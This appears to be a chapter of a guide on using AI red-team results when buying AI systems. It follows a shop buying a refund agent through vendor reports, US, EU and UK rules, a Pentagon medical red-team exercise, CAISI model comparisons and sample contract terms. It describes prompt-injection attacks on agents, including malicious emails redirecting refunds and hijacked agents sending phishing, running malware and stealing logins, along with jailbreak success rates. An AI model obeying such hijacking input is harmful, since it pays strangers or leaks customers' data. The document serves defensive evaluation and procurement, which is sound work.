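An attack loses much of its value as a test once a developer has trained a model on it, because the model may resist that attack without resisting a new one of the same type. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on OpenAI's set of known connector attacks but still failed against some attacks from Gray Swan's Arena. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks out of training, but those attacks also become dated as attackers find new methods and agents gain new tools.

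Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter through new contests. New attacks make scores harder to compare over time, because a model tested in June may face a harder set than one tested in March. Running both models on both sets would show whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the attacks.

The shop can do something similar on a small budget. It can keep its old emails to catch faults that return, and pay a tester for a day each quarter to write new emails. The engineers shouldn't see the new emails until they have finished changing the agent.

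## Using red-team results when buying AI systems

Suppose the shop wants to replace its home-made refund agent with a finished product. A supplier offers one built on a model rented from a large developer, and reports in a one-page summary that experts ran 5,000 attacks on the agent and 99.6% failed. The other 20 worked, but the shop can't tell from the summary whether they produced rude replies or payments to strangers, or whether the supplier has fixed the faults.

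### Reading a vendor's report

| What is often missing | Why the shop needs it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's configuration | The supplier may have tested in English with a 10-euro cap, while the shop has Polish customers and a 50-euro cap | A test with the shop's own settings |
| The tester's independence | The supplier may have steered testers away from the weakest part | Who chose the testers and targets, and who could edit the report |
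| The version tested | The supplier may have changed the model since the test | Dates, the exact model version, filters, tools and permissions |
| Unresolved findings | One attack that still works can cost more than thousands that failed | A list of open faults and their severity |
| Tests after updates | An update can bring back an old fault | Results from after the latest change |

A fee from the supplier doesn't disqualify a report, since someone has to pay testers. A paid tester who picks the targets and can publish without approval is more independent than an unpaid one whose report the supplier edits. Kennedy and colleagues also cite the criticism that in-house tests are poorly blinded, meaning that testers know things that could bias them, such as whose product they are judging.

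The shop needs evidence about both the model and the product. The developer's report can't show that the supplier's refund function ignores order numbers. The supplier may have no report of its own. Kennedy and colleagues point out that companies that build on other firms' models may be unable or unwilling to test them, and instead trust that they are safe enough. Some developers also publish little. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai reported no results of its own on agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

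A supplier that keeps the attack text secret can still give the number of successes, the dates and the kind of harm.

### What US agencies must do

Federal agencies have more formal rules for getting this information than a shop does. As director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, set out what agencies must do when they buy AI. The memo, known as M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. It mixes orders with advice:

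| Subject | Required | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" | Ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use |
| Test data | Use data that the agency has defined for its independent evaluations | Keep the data from the vendor and make it resemble real use |
| Access | Get enough access and time from the vendor, or closely monitor the vendor's own tests and obtain detailed results | Consider building a test environment on the agency's network |
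| During the contract | Keep the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Make the vendor monitor the system and correct unacceptable behaviour |
| New versions | No specific duty to retest each one | Require new versions to meet performance standards, allow a return to the old version, and ask for notice of new features |

M-25-22 doesn't require red-teaming by name, so an agency could satisfy its testing rule with ordinary questions and never try to trick the system. Its advice on new versions is also weaker than a buyer needs. Unless the contract covers new versions, a vendor could replace the model the day after the agency finished testing it.

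Contracts must describe the vendor's testing procedures and must not prevent an agency from sharing the results internally. The memo does not require the agency to publish the results, so a second agency might repeat the same test.

The memo does not cover intelligence agencies, AI bought as part of a national security system, or common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

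A companion memo, M-25-21, is stricter about "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. According to National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause any such use that doesn't meet the memo's minimum requirements. A red-team finding has the most force when it shows that a high-impact system no longer meets one of these requirements. In December 2025, the same White House office added a memo on language models, M-26-04, which concerns truthfulness and political neutrality more than resistance to attack.

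### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, added a standard contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its acquisition regulation, which allowed contracting staff to use it before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that GSA made some changes industry groups had requested.

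The GSA's June 2026 draft applied where a language model would process government data. It placed duties on developers, operators and other companies in the supply chain that might have no direct contract with the government, as *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains. Such a rule helps with AI faults because the company that sells an agent often can't repair the model inside it.

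According to PubK Group, GSA's draft AI contract clause required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours and banned training models with government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also required GSA to give contractors written notice and a chance to correct a breach before ending a contract for cause, and excused contractors from documenting trade secrets. A vendor might try to use a trade-secret exception like this to withhold its test methods.

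The draft was mainly about protecting data. An agent could obey every rule on storing government data and still approve a fraudulent claim, so an agency would need the tests in M-25-22 as well.

GSA says it also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models before their agencies decide what to buy. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a March 2026 agreement under which CAISI will help develop evaluation methods for the platform, including guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. This could save each agency from having to design its own test. But employees who use a model for everyday work aren't attacking it, so they could like a model that is easy to hijack with a malicious email.

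Defense purchases follow partly separate rules. In the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department standardise safety thresholds for procurement and make it possible to red-team systems before deployment, which suggests that neither was routine at the time.

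### Duties and advice in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act requires red-teaming from only a small group of companies. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to conduct and document adversarial tests as part of evaluating their models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The shop gains little directly from this testing duty. The developer must give its documentation of the tests to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't entitle customers to see it. The duty covers large-scale risks, which don't include misdirected refunds. It also applies to the model's developer, and not normally to a supplier that builds a refund agent on the model.

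The Act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, for example through manipulated inputs. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

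In the UK, the government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, comes closer to what a buyer needs, but it is voluntary. Under the code, companies are to test an AI system before deploying it, with the developer's support. The code recommends that the testers be independent and that developers share the test findings with those companies. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A buyer can't demand any of this under the code alone, but it can make the wording binding on the supplier by copying it into a contract.

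Data protection law in both the EU and the UK does apply to the shop. A company that holds personal data has to secure it, and the law lists regular testing of its security measures among the steps that may be appropriate. The law doesn't specify red-teaming, but a shop that let an agent read customers' addresses without ever checking whether a stranger could extract them would have trouble arguing that it had taken suitable care.

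### The Pentagon's test of AI for military medicine

In autumn 2024, the US Defense Department tested language models for two medical uses it was considering: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, which also helped organise the public events at DEF CON and in Singapore.

More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), they volunteered and worked with fictional patients. They wrote requests that staff might make in practice, such as for a summary of a record, and compared three popular models whose names the organisers had hidden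 to prevent bias.

The exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per participant. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but gave few other details. The public therefore doesn't know how many attempts the participants made, how serious the findings were, how many were duplicates, or which model did worst.

This design can give buyers information that a developer's report usually can't. A doctor can notice that a summary has left out an allergy, while a general tester might find the summary fluent and complete. Participants also judged the models on the work the buyer wanted them to do. But they tested three models, and a product with its own filters and access to patient records could behave quite differently.

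There is very little evidence that the exercise changed a purchase. An official said the findings would play a "crucial role" in shaping policy, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Neither this account nor the one in DefenseScoop reports that the department chose or rejected a vendor, or rewrote a contract, because of the findings. In late 2025, the Defense Health Agency tried out an AI tool that records and analyses conversations, but it is unclear whether the exercise influenced that choice.

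The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The datasets could be useful in a tender because every bidder would be tested on the same cases. They would be more useful if the department kept some cases secret.

An agency could show whether a red-team test affected a purchase by recording its preferred bidder before the test, its choice afterwards, and any findings that changed its mind. It could publish that record without revealing any attack text. Tests may often make no difference if price or an existing contract has already determined the choice.

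### Choosing a model with CAISI's comparisons

Most buyers can't test ten models themselves, but they can use another organisation's comparison to draw up a shortlist. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

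With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Small errors in judging are unlikely to explain a difference that large. The 12-fold difference in agent failures is harder to use without the underlying rates. If the American agents failed 0.5% of the time, R1-0528 would fail 6% of the time, but if they failed 5%, it would fail 60%. A shop might be able to contain a 6% failure rate with tight permissions, but would be unlikely to want a system that fails 60% of the time.

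A buyer can't assume that these results apply to all Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran the model as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three places to hide an attack, it found which of 31 public attacks worked best, then tried that attack on new scenarios. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the new scenarios.

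CAISI then used an automated attacker that tailored its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is closer to what a determined fraudster would do, but it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. A buyer could keep GLM-5.2 on a shortlist based on this result, but could not use it to predict how the model would handle a fake courier notice.

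In other tests, the model refused most overtly malicious cyber requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The shop can largely ignore these results, but a company that offers a general chatbot to the public can't, and an overall security ranking would hide that difference.

The way CAISI runs the models also limits what buyers can conclude. CAISI downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, and it warns that tests through the developers' online services could give different results, especially for security. In the GLM-5.2 security tests, the closed American models had their developers' usual filters on, while the open models had no extra filters. That comparison is fair for a buyer who would run the open model without extra filters, but it may understate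 the security of an open model whose supplier adds good ones.

Many comparisons measure how capable a model is, but the shop can't learn from that whether a forwarded email can redirect a refund. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put Chinese models roughly eight months behind American ones in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on the model's skill at cyber tasks.

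CAISI also has a political role. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". The centre is now called CAISSI, and its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and it did report that a Chinese model had resisted every public hijacking attack. But buyers outside the US may want a second test from an organisation without that mission.

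Buyers also can't count on finding a comparison of the model they want. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which led critics to worry that findings could be altered or muted. By early December, however, NIST listed an item about GLM-5.3, a model released in August, and a new draft guide open for comment, so the centre is publishing at least some work.

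There is little public evidence that these comparisons have changed what anyone bought. Even if agencies avoided DeepSeek after the 2025 evaluation, the test might not have been the reason, because they were already supposed to favour American AI under M-25-22.

The shop could still use the comparisons to pick two models, ask the supplier for a version of the agent built on each, and have the same testers attack both. If refunds can go only to the original card, a modest difference in hijacking rates may matter less to the shop than price or how many honest customers each version turns away.

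### Contract terms for the refund agent

The shop can use its contract to obtain what the one-page summary left out. The following terms are a starting point for its lawyer.

**Test access.** *The Supplier will give the Shop and its chosen testers a separate copy of the Agent for 15 working days before acceptance, and again for each retest. The copy will have the same model version, instructions, filters, tools and permissions as the live service. The Supplier will obtain any permission needed from the model's developer. It will not read the test emails or use them to change the Agent until the test ends. Before signing, it will list every critical or serious fault that it knows to be open.*

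The ban on reading test emails follows the advice in M-25-22 to keep test data from the vendor. The shop can't fully enforce the ban, because the supplier runs the copy and could read its logs. Writing some new emails for every test reduces what the supplier would gain by cheating.

**Acceptance and time to fix.** *The Shop will accept the Agent only if it meets the limits below. A fault is reproducible if it occurs in at least two of 20 reruns. The time to fix starts when the Shop sends the conversation number and the steps to reproduce the fault.*

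| Severity | Fault | Limit for acceptance | Deadline after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent sends a refund to an account the customer did not choose, or reveals another customer's address | No reproducible case | Block the action within 4 hours and fix the fault within 10 working days |
| Serious | The agent pays refunds that the policy forbids, or refuses valid requests | At most two forbidden refunds in 200 attempts, and at most six refusals in 300 valid requests | Limit the losses within 2 working days and fix the fault within 20 |
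| Minor | The agent makes a mistake that puts no money or personal data at risk, such as replying in the wrong language | None | Fix the fault within three months |

The limit for critical faults applies to what the whole agent does, so the supplier can meet it even if attackers can fool the model. Contestants have broken every model they attacked, but the supplier can still restrict refunds to the original card and withhold addresses the model doesn't need.

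How strict the limit on forbidden refunds is depends on who does the testing. The shop's old agent paid 20 forbidden refunds in 200 attempts, so meeting a limit of two would take a large improvement, but only if the new testers are as skilled as the old ones. The shop should therefore choose the testers, ideally the same people as before, because a supplier would have an incentive to choose weak ones.

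The limit on refusals keeps the supplier from passing the test with an agent that refuses nearly everyone.

**Notice of changes.** *The Supplier will give the Shop 15 working days' notice before changing the model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions. It will keep the previous version available for 30 days after the change. It may make an urgent security fix without notice if it informs the Shop within one working day. The same terms apply to any model that the Agent uses when its main model is unavailable.*

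The supplier can't promise that the developer will keep an old model running, or that a government won't order it shut down, as happened with Fable 5. This is why the last sentence covers the backup model. The shop should test the backup before relying on it, or agree that staff will handle refunds until the main model returns.

**Right to retest.** *The Shop may retest the Agent after any change or fix, and once every quarter. The Supplier will pay for a retest that shows that a fault it reported as fixed is still reproducible. The Shop may end the contract without charge if a critical fault stays open for 30 days. It may report any fault to the model's developer or to CERT/CC at any time, and may publish a general description 90 days after reporting it to the Supplier.*

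The contract should also state how many clean runs count as a successful retest, because 20 would be too few for a fault that rarely occurs. The right to tell others about a fault helps the supplier's other customers, whose systems may have the same fault and who may have no testers of their own.

A small shop may not get all of this from a supplier that sells the same agent to thousands of customers on standard terms. It could give up the quarterly retests first and insist on the test copy and notice of changes. If the supplier refuses those too, the shop can ask its payment company to allow refunds only to the original card, with a limit of perhaps 500 euros a day. Those limits would still apply if the supplier changed the model without notice.
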